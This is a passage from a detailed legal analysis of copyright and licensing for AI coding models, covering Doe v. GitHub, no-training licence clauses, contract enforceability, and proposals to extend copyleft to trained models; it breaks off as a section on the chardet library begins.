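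The court in Doe v. GitHub treated Copilot much like a programmer who writes out a colleague's function from memory. Such a programmer may infringe the colleague's copyright but has not deleted a notice from any file.

The reasoning is harder to accept when the output is verbatim. Under ordinary copyright principles, a word-for-word reproduction is a copy, not a new work, whoever or whatever produces it. The programmers had alleged "essentially verbatim" copies, and the third prohibition covers distributing copies, but only if somebody has already removed the CMI. If the model generated the function without access to a copy that carried CMI, nobody removed any. The ruling therefore gives developers more protection on output than Bersh's proposal would have.

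### Similarity as evidence of removal

The court required plaintiffs to allege that the defendant removed or altered CMI on copies of existing works, rather than simply adopting Judge Tigar's rule. It held that a similar work without the CMI is not enough by itself. CCIA, which had asked for this outcome, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

Suppose a rival company sells a date parser that matches the maintainer's file almost line for line, including a misspelt comment, but has different variable names and no copyright notice. Renaming the variables would not protect the rival from liability. Even if nobody saw the rival delete the notice, a jury could infer that an employee started with the maintainer's file and removed the notice, because that best explains the match.

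The same match in Copilot's output is weaker evidence that attribution was removed. According to the complaint itself, Copilot predicts the most likely code, so the best explanation for the match is memorisation. If so, there is no copy with attribution to remove it from when Copilot generates the code.

Coding agents may be harder to classify. When an agent opens the maintainer's file, its context window contains a copy of the file, including the notice. If it then writes the same function into a user's project without the notice, the case looks more like that of an employee who copies a file and removes the header. The agent's maker could respond that the original file is unchanged and that the agent wrote a new one, and it would still be unclear who intended the omission. No appeals court appears to have ruled on such a case. Evidence would be easier to get than for training, because the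 agent's log may record which file it opened.

### Notices stripped before training

The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies removed CMI earlier, when they prepared the code for training. Lawyers call this the input theory. It fits the statute's wording better, because a developer who cleans a dataset handles existing copies, and the cleaning program may delete their notices.

The court refused to consider the input theory because the programmers hadn't properly raised it in the trial court, so it remains undecided. According to the opinion, as quoted by Vaughan-Nichols, the complaint "is not about training. It just isn't." Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers hadn't given enough notice that they wanted to pursue the theory.

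A future plaintiff would first need evidence about how the company prepared its data. For Copilot, the little public evidence is mixed. Copilot once recited the GPL at the start of an empty file, so OpenAI cannot have stripped every licence header. But a file whose licence is in a separate LICENSE document can lose its notice without anyone deleting it. Courts would have to decide whether a developer "removes" copyright management information (CMI) by copying one file without the other.

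The knowledge requirement is a bigger obstacle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, book authors also claimed that Meta had stripped copyright notices from their work. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on that claim shortly after his fair-use ruling. He reasoned that if the training was fair use, removing the notices could not have concealed an infringement. The input theory may therefore succeed only where training is unlawful, and there the plaintiff could usually sue for infringement too. It would still help authors who never registered their code, because they can't easily sue for infringement.

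Trial judges outside the Ninth Circuit have been more receptive to CMI claims. Sookman (2025) describes a December 2025 ruling in which Judge Sidney Stein in New York confirmed that publishers can sue OpenAI over the intentional removal of CMI. In California, however, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed CMI from art used to train its AI, though the artist may try again (Law360, *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

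### How other AI companies have used the ruling

On 17 September, within a day of the decision in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic told Judge Lee, who is hearing the music publishers' case over song lyrics, that the decision bears on the publishers' claim about copyright management information (CMI). It offered to file a short extra brief. PayAuthors lists the hearing on both sides' motions for 21 October 2026.

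The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* binds Judge Lee, whose court is in California. It should defeat any argument that Claude violates section 1202(b) merely by printing lyrics without the songwriter's name. But the publishers also allege that Anthropic chose a text-extraction tool because it dropped copyright notices from web pages. This claim concerns the training inputs rather than Claude's output. The publishers raised it properly, and the Ninth Circuit left the issue open. Judge Lee's decision could be the first real test of such a claim since that ruling.

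Courts in New York, where many of the publishers' cases against OpenAI are pending, may follow the Ninth Circuit but don't have to.

### The claims that remain

Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court answered a narrow question about one provision. It did not decide whether the companies honoured the programmers' licences. O'Brien said nearly all such licences clearly require people to keep the notices. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces the GPL, said it is "very easy to overread this decision". She stressed that the judges had acknowledged that generated code may infringe copyright.

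EFF's Mullin welcomed the limit on section 1202 because it prevents a new source of liability for programmers as well as AI companies. The two readings are compatible because the ruling removes the claim with fixed damages but leaves ordinary copyright law unchanged.

The programmers do not appear to have asked the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, which they would normally have had to do within fourteen days. They have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, unless they get an extension. The Court usually prefers to take cases on questions that appeals courts disagree about, and no other appeals court has yet taken the opposite view on generated output.

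If the Supreme Court declines review, the case continues before Judge Tigar on two contract claims. The programmers' first claim is that all three companies broke the open-source licences by supplying code without the required notices. Their second, against GitHub alone, is that it sold their code through Copilot. GitHub's terms at the time stated that users had not given it the right to sell their content.

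GitHub has a possible defence that OpenAI lacks. Its users had separately agreed to let it store, parse and display their code and make incidental copies to provide and improve its service, so GitHub can argue that it never needed the open-source licences. OpenAI had no such agreement with those users and would have to rely on fair use, the licences themselves, or permission obtained through GitHub. All three companies can also argue that copyright law pre-empts the contract claims, an issue that arises for any licence restricting AI training.

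The programmers might receive little money even if they win. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the June 2024 ruling also dismissed the requests for unjust enrichment and punitive damages. The programmers would have to prove how much money they lost because their free code was reproduced without credit. Does 3 and 4 cannot seek damages for past copying because they never found Copilot reproducing their code, and most members of the proposed class are probably in the same position. That will also make it hard to persuade the judge that thousands of programmers share one claim.

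The programmers can still ask for an order requiring the companies to supply the notices. This would address their original grievance better than damages would, and GitHub's code referencing feature can already find a matching repository and its licence for at least some output. The order would depend on the licence applying to what Copilot does, which the companies dispute.

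## Licence clauses that forbid or restrict AI training

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* rely on licences that don't mention AI. Authors who publish new code can instead choose a licence with a no-training clause, which forbids using the code to train AI models.

Licence clauses that forbid or restrict AI training are about as old as Copilot. In June 2021, the month GitHub first previewed Copilot, onatm's *License Against the Machine* allowed "every organic person" to copy and change some code as long as nobody trained AI models on it. Most later examples add a sentence or two to a well-known licence.

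### Short clauses added to familiar licences

The *1-Clause BSD NON-AI License* lets people use and redistribute the code if they keep the notice and don't use the code "for the purpose of training or improving machine learning algorithms". Including the code in a training dataset counts as a breach.

The word "use" is ambiguous because people both read source code and run it. Suppose the maintainer of the date-parsing library from earlier adopts this licence. A hospital runs the library to tidy the dates in its records, then trains a model on those records to predict how many beds it will need. The hospital has not trained anything on the library's source code, but it has used the library for the purpose of training a machine-learning algorithm, a use the maintainer probably never meant to forbid.

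*NoAiLicense*, by 28pins, offers an even broader addendum for MIT, Apache or GPL projects. It forbids people to use the software to train, improve, validate "or otherwise help" any kind of machine learning, and it overrides any conflicting part of the licence. Its examples of machine learning include k-nearest neighbours, a decades-old method that classifies an item by the most similar known ones. A botanist who sorts leaf measurements this way could not use a date library covered by the addendum in the same program.

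dumindunuwan, in *MIT Non-AI License*, forbids training, fine-tuning and validation "without prior written permission from the copyright holders". The exception lets the author sell permission.

### The Auditable Commercial License

The *Auditable Commercial License (ACL) v1.0* (2026) is a more careful attempt. MarketAlly, an Estonian company, published it for businesses that want to let customers inspect their source code. Customers may read, run and modify the code internally, but may not redistribute it or offer it as a hosted service. Section 2.3 covers AI training.

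The clause first prohibits knowingly using the code as training data, so someone who doesn't know the code is going into a training set does not break the rule. This protects a customer whose employee pastes a file into a chatbot without realising that the vendor trains on conversations. But it also means the owner has to prove what the other side knew, which an ordinary copyright infringement claim doesn't require. A company that collects code in bulk could say it never saw the licence. That excuse would be less convincing from a company that runs a licence scanner over everything it collects, as BigCode did.

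The section then has a safe harbour for ordinary use of AI tools. Programmers often use editors that send parts of the open files to a coding model's vendor. Without a safe harbour, a customer might worry that fixing a bug with Copilot breaks the licence.

The last part, called a flow-through obligation, requires the customer to extend the restriction to its AI vendors. Customers would mostly meet it by choosing plans whose terms exclude training, or by opting out. MUI, which makes user-interface components, tells its staff to switch off training in Copilot, Claude Code and Codex because AI providers offer no way to allow training on its open-source code but not its commercial code.

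The vendor is not a party to the ACL, so if it trains on the code anyway, the owner's contract claim is against the customer, who may in turn have a claim against the vendor. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how AI vendors use contracts in a similar way, to control what people and systems learn through using AI. Copyright and patent law give no one ownership of what is learned.

The ban on training is temporary. Each version moves to the Apache License four years after release, and that license lets anyone copy the code for any purpose. If the company goes bankrupt, abandons the product or stays silent for 180 days, the current version moves sooner, thirty days after that event.

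An owner can also undermine the ban by publishing the code in a public GitHub repository. MarketAlly suggests putting the licence file at the root of the repository, but an owner who uses GitHub has separately agreed to terms that let GitHub and Microsoft train on the user's code. GitHub would therefore not need permission under the ACL.

### Conditions and promises

Some licence terms are conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and others are promises the user makes in return for that permission. A user who breaks a condition is copying without permission, which is infringement unless an exception applies. If the user breaks a promise, they still have permission to copy, so the author can sue only for breach of contract and normally has to prove a loss.

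*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the model-train case, depended on this difference. The trial judge had treated the duty to keep the credits as a promise. In 2008 the appeals court held that it was a condition, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user kept the credits, and those words normally create a condition under California law. Robert Jacobsen could therefore sue for infringement and seek an order to stop the copying. The trial judge still refused him a preliminary order in 2009 because he had not shown enough evidence of harm, and the parties settled in 2010.

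The BSD version lists its ban after the words "provided that the following conditions are met", so it has a good chance of counting as a condition. The 28pins addendum only states that the software "may not be used" for machine learning and calls such use a violation, so whether its ban is a condition is more open to dispute.

The Ninth Circuit added in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is linked to copying or another right that copyright gives the owner. Blizzard's terms forbade *World of Warcraft* players to use bots, programs that play the game automatically. Players who used bots broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had no such link. A ban on training passes this test more easily, since a developer has to copy the code to train on it.

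### Where the developer needs no permission

If training is fair use, a licence condition has no effect under copyright law, however well drafted it is. Creative Commons acknowledges this in its guide to following its own licences at every stage of training, where it warns readers that they will probably do more than the law or the licences require.

An author who uses a no-training clause is in the same position on training as one who publishes code with no licence, but everyone else gets permission to use the code.

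A no-training clause could still matter if fair use fails as a defence. An AI developer sued over MIT-licensed code has a second defence, because the licence allows copying for free, but a licence with a no-training clause does not provide it. In *Fair Source Software in the AI age*, Whitacre and Zee (2026) argue that the broad, technology-neutral permission in open-source licences makes claims against AI companies much harder to bring.

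A clause restricting AI training might also help the author slightly in arguing against fair use. An author who offers paid permission to train can claim to have lost a fee, but that argument is weak unless somebody has bought such permission. Refusing permission doesn't help, since the Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that being denied permission does not weigh against fair use.

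In the EU, a no-training clause can also serve as the reservation of rights that stops companies from relying on the text and data mining exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains that the lower court in Hamburg required the reservation to be explicit and clear about the works and uses it covers, but did not require it to mention "text and data mining". A plain ban on AI training should meet that standard, though it must also be machine-readable.

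### Whether a scraper agreed to the terms

People can promise not to do things that copyright law would otherwise allow, so authors may turn to contract law where copyright doesn't restrict a use. Whitacre and Zee make this argument for Sentry, a software company whose licence bars customers from using its code to compete with it. They say people agree to the licence when they access the source code. They are concerned with competitors who use AI to clone a product, but an author could make the same argument about training.

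*Software License Agreement* (Nique_372 and Leo, 2026) states that anyone who accesses the software agrees to terms that restrict AI training, but a visitor has to open the repository before reading that sentence. US courts ask whether the other side had reasonable notice of the terms and did something, beyond accessing the software, that showed agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could see only by scrolling down past the download button. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link to the terms on every page was not enough to bind customers, because the site never asked them to click anything to accept the terms.

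*Register.com v. Verio* (2004) is more helpful to authors. Verio, an internet company, queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each reply came with conditions on how Verio could use the data. Verio admitted that it knew the conditions, and the court held that it had accepted them by continuing to take the data. An author could try to create the same situation by writing to an AI company about the licence. If the company then kept collecting new versions of the code, it would have a harder time denying that it had agreed to the licence.

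This works only if the company collects the code from the author, because a contract binds only the people who made it. A developer who takes the file from Software Heritage or from a dataset on Hugging Face may never have dealt with the author. A copyright owner, by contrast, can sue anyone who copies without permission, wherever they found the copy. The ACL's training terms are therefore most useful against paying customers, who have knowingly accepted the licence and have a business relationship to protect.

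Laws against unauthorised computer access are a poor substitute for agreement to terms. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting public web pages probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a newer case about Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself and broke the site's terms, and in March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. In August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside because it doubted that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers in the legal sense. Public code is usually available without an account, so its developers would have a weaker case than Amazon's.

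### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Even if a scraper agreed to the licence, it can argue that the US Copyright Act pre-empts the author's contract claim. The Act displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to a copyright claim. A contract claim survives if it includes something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Courts disagree about whether a promise not to copy is enough.

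- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a CD-ROM of telephone listings and put them online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence even though copyright didn't protect the listings. It reasoned that copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agree to it.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the lyrics site Genius alleged that Google and a partner had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act pre-empted the claim, because at bottom it was a complaint about copying.
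- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed a claim that a data company had broken X's terms by scraping public posts. He objected that X was trying to run a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

Code authors are better placed than Genius and X, which didn't own the copyright in the material others copied. But Alsup's concern about private copyright systems would still apply if training were fair use, because the contract would forbid something copyright law deliberately allows.

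*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* is the main test of whether people can enforce an open-source licence as a contract. The Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL software in it and asked for the source code. It sued in 2021, as a customer rather than an author of the software, because it considered Vizio's answers inadequate. A California judge ruled in December 2023 that the Copyright Act did not pre-empt the claim (DLA Piper, 2024).

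That ruling gives limited support to a no-training clause. The Conservancy wants Vizio to hand over source code, which copyright law doesn't require of anyone, so the promise clearly adds a duty. A promise not to train is mostly a promise not to copy for a certain purpose, which is closer to what Genius wanted to enforce. A promise to pay for training would be safer from pre-emption. In *Grosso v. Miramax* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not pre-empt a screenwriter's claim that a film company had implicitly promised to pay for his idea.

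Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) covers two later rulings in the Vizio case. In December 2025 the judge held that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software on the device. In February 2026 the judge sent the main dispute to trial, including whether any buyer can enforce the licence. The jury would also have to decide whether Vizio made a separate promise through an on-screen menu that offered the source code. Torque News reported that the trial was due to run from 10 to 19 August 2026, but no verdict appears to have been reported.

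A win for the Conservancy would let many more people enforce the GPL, but it would not settle whether AI developers agree to a licence when they train on the code it covers. Vizio needs the GPL to ship copies of the software in its televisions, whereas an AI developer that relies on fair use denies needing a licence at all. The remaining contract claims in *Doe v. GitHub* raise the question of agreement more directly.

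### Proving that a model was trained on the code

The author must also show that a particular company trained on the code. This is easy only if the company names a public dataset with a lookup page, as BigCode does.

Server logs can show that a company's crawler fetched the files, but not what the company did with them afterwards. They don't help if the company got its copy from GitHub or an archive. Output that matches the code is stronger evidence, as the plaintiffs' tests in *Doe v. GitHub* show. But a little-used project under an unusual licence is unlikely to appear often enough in the training data for a model to reproduce it.

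An author could plant a marker, such as a function with a nonsense name that returns an arbitrary number, and later check whether a model can produce the number. A model will rarely learn a marker that appears only once among trillions of training tokens. Repeating the marker in many files would make learning it more likely, but model developers delete near-identical files before training.

A no-training clause applies only to versions released with it. If the maintainer of the date library published under the MIT License until March and added a ban in April, the MIT permission for the March version would still stand. To prove a breach, the maintainer would need a match with something written after the change. Code that has stayed the same since March, which is likely to be most of a mature library, cannot provide that evidence.

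A court can order a company to open its records only after the author has filed a complaint specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Under the ACL, the author also has to prove knowledge.

Owners of AI models have a similar problem when they try to restrict how others use them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and argued that new tools are needed to track whether users comply.

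### Why these licences are not open source

*The Open Source Definition* rules out licences that restrict the use of a program in "a specific field of endeavor", such as AI training. A licence that excluded AI companies altogether, or gave permission only to organic persons, would also break its rule against discriminating against persons or groups.

The definition's first criterion, on free redistribution, bars a licence from restricting or charging a royalty for the sale of the software as part of a larger collection. A dataset of source code is arguably such a collection, so a clause that keeps code out of datasets probably fails this criterion. A fee for training alone might pass, since it is not a fee for redistribution, but it would still fail the criterion on fields of endeavour because only one kind of user would pay. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative,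 2006) explains that without the first criterion, licensors would be tempted to give up the long-term gains of sharing for short-term sales.

At a panel reported by LWN, the lawyer Pamela Chestek said that one-off licences defeat the purpose of the definition. She said it was meant to make open-source software easy to adopt by letting users know at once what they may do with it.

Authors who add a ban should stop calling their code open source. Neo4j, a database company, had licensed its software under the Affero GPL with an added ban on selling. Competitors removed the ban and advertised their version as "free and open-source". US courts found that description false. The Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* treats the case as support for its definition of open source, but the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2022) points out that neither court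 mentioned the organisation and that the appeals ruling is not a precedent. That ruling rested on the competitors having no right to remove the ban. The ACL avoids the problem by stating that it is "source-available" and not an open-source licence.

### One restricted file in a larger project

If an MIT-licensed web framework accepts a contributor's file under the BSD version with the training ban, the other files stay under the MIT License, but anyone who ships the whole framework has to follow the extra condition for that file. The maintainers can no longer describe the whole project as MIT-licensed, and a company that allows only a fixed list of licences may stop using it.

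A much smaller restriction once had this effect. The author of a popular library for JSON, a data format, added a line to its licence requiring people to use the software for good and not evil. The Apache Software Foundation put the licence in Category X, its list of licences for software that its projects may not include. Burch cited the episode in a 2023 talk on such licences and AI at the foundation's conference, and linked to Open JSON, a replacement.

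The restricted file puts off careful users, but dataset builders may not notice the restriction. BigCode labelled files by the licence documents around them, so it would probably have labelled this one MIT.

A GPL project cannot include the file, because anyone who distributes the combined program must offer all of it under the GPL without further restrictions. Under version 3, a distributor that can't satisfy both the GPL and a conflicting duty may not distribute the program (Kühn, 2026, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*).

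Section 7 of GPL version 3 almost certainly does not allow authors to add the training ban to a GPL project, although 28pins says it does. The section lists the extra terms that authors may add, such as warranty disclaimers and limits on trademark use, and the list does not include bans on a kind of use. The Affero GPL has the same section. *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (2023), an order by a federal court in California, notes that any added term not on the list counts as a "further restriction", which the licence allows recipients to remove.

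A recipient might therefore delete the ban and train on the code. But the trial court in the Neo4j case held that recipients cannot remove a restriction that the original owner added, according to the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*. *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) describes the Software Freedom Conservancy's challenge to that reading on appeal, and no decision appears to have been reported. Version 2 of the GPL does not give recipients a right to remove added restrictions. The Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) says that users who receive code under version 2 with a contradictory ban must assume the strictest reading.

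### When the cost may be worth paying

A no-training clause does most community libraries more harm than good. The maintainer immediately loses users and contributors in exchange for a restriction that may have no force in the United States and is hard to enforce anywhere. Molly White makes a related argument that paywalls, registration pages and tests for humans often keep out the people authors wanted to reach. Stefano Maffulli (2026), a former head of the Open Source Initiative, told a developer on its mailing list that a copyright licence may not be able to achieve any of the developer's aims, which included attribution. He suggested looking at systems for signalling preferences to crawlers.

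The trade-off is better for a company that would otherwise keep its code secret, because it never depended on strangers building that code into their own projects. Publishing the code lets customers inspect it for security flaws, and under the ACL every version eventually becomes open source. The company already has contracts with its customers, so it can show that they agreed to the licence, and it can ask them to choose AI tools that don't train on their input.

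Some authors may accept the drawbacks of a no-training clause because the law is unsettled. If American courts eventually decide that training on code needs permission, authors who used the MIT License will already have given it for every version they released, while those with a no-training clause could still refuse or charge. Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, has proposed a paid alternative called Post-Open.

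An author can ban AI training on some of their code without banning it on the rest. For example, a company can leave its main library under the MIT License, so that people keep adopting it, and put the training ban only on paid add-ons. It should keep those add-ons in a separate repository that isn't public on GitHub, with their own licence file.

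## Extending copyleft from code to models

Most copyleft authors were willing to let others use their code but asked for reciprocity. Some of them similarly want AI companies that train on copyleft code to share the resulting model and whatever others need to change it. This could cost a company that sells access to a secret model far more than a licence fee.

In March 2026, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, urged AI developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the software's source code. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reproduces the statement. The FSF had received a notice about the *Bartz* settlement because Anthropic's training data included *Free as in Freedom*, a book by Sam Williams whose copyright the FSF holds. Boing Boing covered the FSF's response under the title *Free Software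 Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*.

"Threatens" is too strong a word for what the FSF said, which was that it was a small organisation and had to pick its battles. Its legal position was also weak, because the judge had already held that training on the books was fair use, and the book's licence lets anyone use it for any purpose without payment. A court that finds infringement normally awards money or forbids further copying. It doesn't order the defendant to publish a model, so the FSF would have had to negotiate for that.

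### Whether the GPL already covers models

Programmers have asked since Copilot's first preview whether the GPL already extends to models trained on GPL'd code. DeVault raised the question within weeks in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* (2021), disclosing that he had founded a competitor to GitHub. In November 2025, Shuji Sado, who chairs Open Source Group Japan, surveyed the theory in *The current state of the theory that GPL propagates to AI models*. No court had accepted it by then. According to Terms.law, the survey also found that the FSF, the Open Source Initiative and the Software Freedom Conservancy were wary of trying to establish the theory as legal precedent.

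For the GPL to cover a model, four things must be true:

1. Training on the code requires the copyright holder's permission.
2. The weights contain the code, or are a work based on it.
3. The developer distributes the weights.
4. The model has something that counts as source code, which the developer can hand over.

Under the GPL's definitions, whether a model is "based on" the code it was trained on depends on whether training requires copyright permission. Version 3 defines a work as "based on" a program if somebody copied or adapted the program "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". Version 2 uses copyright law's concept of a derivative work. If training is fair use, a model isn't "based on" its training code in the GPL's sense, however much it learned from the code.

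Sado (2024) explains in *Curious about derived works and AI* that Japanese courts also judge training and output separately, under a 2018 change to copyright law. Training is generally lawful in Japan, but the GPL can still bind someone who distributes output that closely resembles GPL code.

Suppose that training does need permission. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley and Feder Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a particular work only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. The Munich court that decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* has since applied similar reasoning to Suno, a music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court inferred memorisation from matches too long and complex to be chance, and rejected Suno's argument that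 its weights hold only learned patterns.

*GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes a model of 5 million weights that had memorised version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, from 1994, and could write it out. A programmer built this extreme example to challenge a draft definition of open-source AI, published the project under the MIT License and pointed out that the model met the definition. That kernel had about 176,000 lines of code, so the model had nearly thirty weights for every line, and few people would deny that it contains the kernel. StarCoder2, by contrast, has far too few weights to hold its training data.

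Tests by Ding and colleagues suggest that some Claude models have memorised large parts of particular projects. If one of those projects were under the GPL, its author could argue that the weights contain a copy of it. An author whose code the model had learned from but not memorised could not make that argument, at least under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect.

The clearest obstacle to extending copyleft to models is that the GPL's duty to share source code applies only when a work is distributed. Companies that sell access to Claude or GPT-6 keep the weights, so the GPL would bind only developers who publish theirs, which is an odd result for a licence meant to reward sharing. The Affero GPL also requires sharing source code with network users, but only for modified versions of the program, so programmers who use it would still have to show that a model is a modified version of their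 code.

### What would count as a model's source code

The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes. *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, compares weights to object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source. Both determine what a program does without showing how to change it. On this view, a model's source is its training data and scripts.

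The analogy is only partly right, because developers routinely adapt a published model by continuing to train its weights on new examples, while programmers almost never improve a program by editing its object code. For that purpose the weights are the preferred form. But someone who wants to remove a bias that came from the original data, or to check what the model learned from, also needs the data.

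Even a full release might not let anyone rebuild the model. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that copyleft has relied on a stable link between source code and the program it produces. A model also depends on its training settings, software and hardware. The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports that Hatta therefore proposes reproducible builds, which let outsiders repeat the process and check the result, as a technical counterpart to copyleft.

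A harder problem is that the theory would apply to every copyleft project in the dataset at once. The Linux kernel is licensed only under version 2 of the GPL, whose terms conflict with version 3's. If a model were based on both the kernel and a version 3 program, its developer couldn't lawfully distribute it at all, even by publishing everything. Such mixtures are probably common. inno3 cites a count of about 16 million strong-copyleft notices among 171 million comments at the start of files in training datasets.

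Developers could avoid this by leaving copyleft code out, as BigCode did. Sado's survey warned that the theory could lead companies to exclude data and close their models to avoid lawsuits, with no gain for free software. Winning a case wouldn't guarantee the model's release, because a developer who breaks the GPL can withdraw the model and pay damages instead.

Licensing a model under the GPL wouldn't automatically put the code it writes under the GPL. Version 3 covers a program's output "only if the output, given its content, constitutes a covered work". A date function the model wrote afresh would not be covered, but a close copy of someone's GPL function would be, whatever the model's own licence. According to birdculture's *FSF Examines Licensing Implications of Large Language Models for Free Software*, the FSF's licensing lab was still examining how generated code relates to training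 data in 2025.

### The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

If the GPL doesn't cover models, programmers could write a licence that does. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, the Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence. When a developer trains a generative model on code under this licence, the licence treats the model as a derivative work and requires the developer to make the model open.

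Accounts differ on how much the developer must release. The DropTimes says it must release the model's architecture and training data, while Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* says it must release key information about them. The difference matters because a company can usually describe its dataset without infringing anyone's rights, but publishing the dataset means distributing copies of millions of other people's works.

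Claudio Novelli, one of the five authors, told Open Source For You (*Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*) that AI companies had benefited from open-source code "but their resulting models are not really open". The licence is meant to change that and to discourage companies from advertising closed systems as open. Shanklin and colleagues accept that open models are easier to misuse and say the licence needs regulation alongside it.

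They also concede that the licence works only if training is not fair use. The same limit applies to a no-training clause. The licence therefore has little force in the United States as long as other judges take the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as models. It would gain force if more courts followed the reasoning in *Ross*.

Europe looks more promising, because the licence could also serve as a reservation of rights there. The developer would then need the author's permission and could get it only by accepting the terms, whereas a no-training clause would refuse permission altogether.

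In December 2025 the Open Source Initiative's mailing list discussed a draft licence that declared model weights to be derivative works. Sado (2025), in *Total Reciprocity Public License (TRPL v1.0)*, replied that where a country's law does not treat weights that way, the clause can operate only as a contractual promise by the person who downloaded the code. Such a promise can't bind someone who trains a new model on an existing model's answers and never saw the licence. Sado suggested limiting the clause to cases where identifiable parts of the program end up in the output.

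The bigger weakness is that a single developer has little bargaining power. If the maintainer of the date library from earlier adopts the CCAI licence, an AI company that reads it can either publish its whole model or drop one library from a dataset of millions of projects, and it will drop the library. The library's older MIT versions would stay available anyway. The licence could change companies' behaviour only if the developers of a large amount of valuable code adopted it together.

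There is also a dispute over whether such a licence is open source. inno3 warns that it may reach beyond the software it covers, which could conflict with the Open Source Definition's rule against restricting other software.

### Testing the licence on a hosted model

A company could train on the library, keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. If the duty to release begins when somebody distributes the model, as in the ordinary GPL, the company would not have to release anything. This would exempt most of the leading coding models.

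Under copyright law, a duty to release a model doesn't have to begin when the model is distributed. In the United States, copying a work or making a derivative from it requires permission, even in private, unless an exception applies. A licence can therefore attach conditions to the training itself. The CCAI proposal ties its terms to training, so it could in principle cover a hosted model, as long as the release duty doesn't depend on distribution.

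Triggering the duty on training alone would give up a freedom that free-software advocates value. The GNU Project's definition of free software includes the freedom to modify a program privately without telling anyone, but a hospital that trained a small model on the library for its own staff would have to publish the model. A trigger based on network use by outsiders would exempt the hospital and still cover the company. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* has special terms for network access, but it applies to models whose makers chose it, so it doesn't help authors whose code somebody else trained on.

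The maintainer would also find it harder to prove that a hosted model had trained on the library, because outsiders can study only its answers, not its weights.

### Models shipped inside copyleft programs

inno3's own proposal is narrower and avoids most of these disputes. It concerns copyleft programs that include a model, whatever that model learned from. Imagine that the maintainers of the GPL-covered scheduling program from earlier add a small model that predicts which patients will miss appointments. A clinic that receives the program gets the ordinary source code and a file of weights it can't sensibly change.

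Under the proposed note, the model is part of the program, and recipients need the means to modify it. Those means include the architecture, the weights, the training code and settings, and instructions for putting a modified model back into the program. If the distributor can't lawfully share the training data, it can instead provide a description detailed enough to assemble an equivalent dataset. That would probably be the only option for a clinic's private appointment records.

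The note records how the copyright holders interpret the licence but doesn't change its terms. Linus Torvalds did the same when he stated that ordinary programs running on Linux don't fall under the kernel's GPL. A judge could disagree with the note, but a distributor would find it harder to claim to have misunderstood the licence. The note was still a draft in June 2026, after inno3 revised it in response to comments from the FSF and others. It excludes models that a program only calls through a public interface, so the distributor of a scheduler that sent its records to a hosted model would not have to provide users with anything about that model.

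### Rewriting a copyleft library: chardet

Some programmers are instead using models to escape copyleft. The best-known dispute concerns chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs use a library but keeps changes to the library itself under the LGPL. He left public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library for more than a decade.

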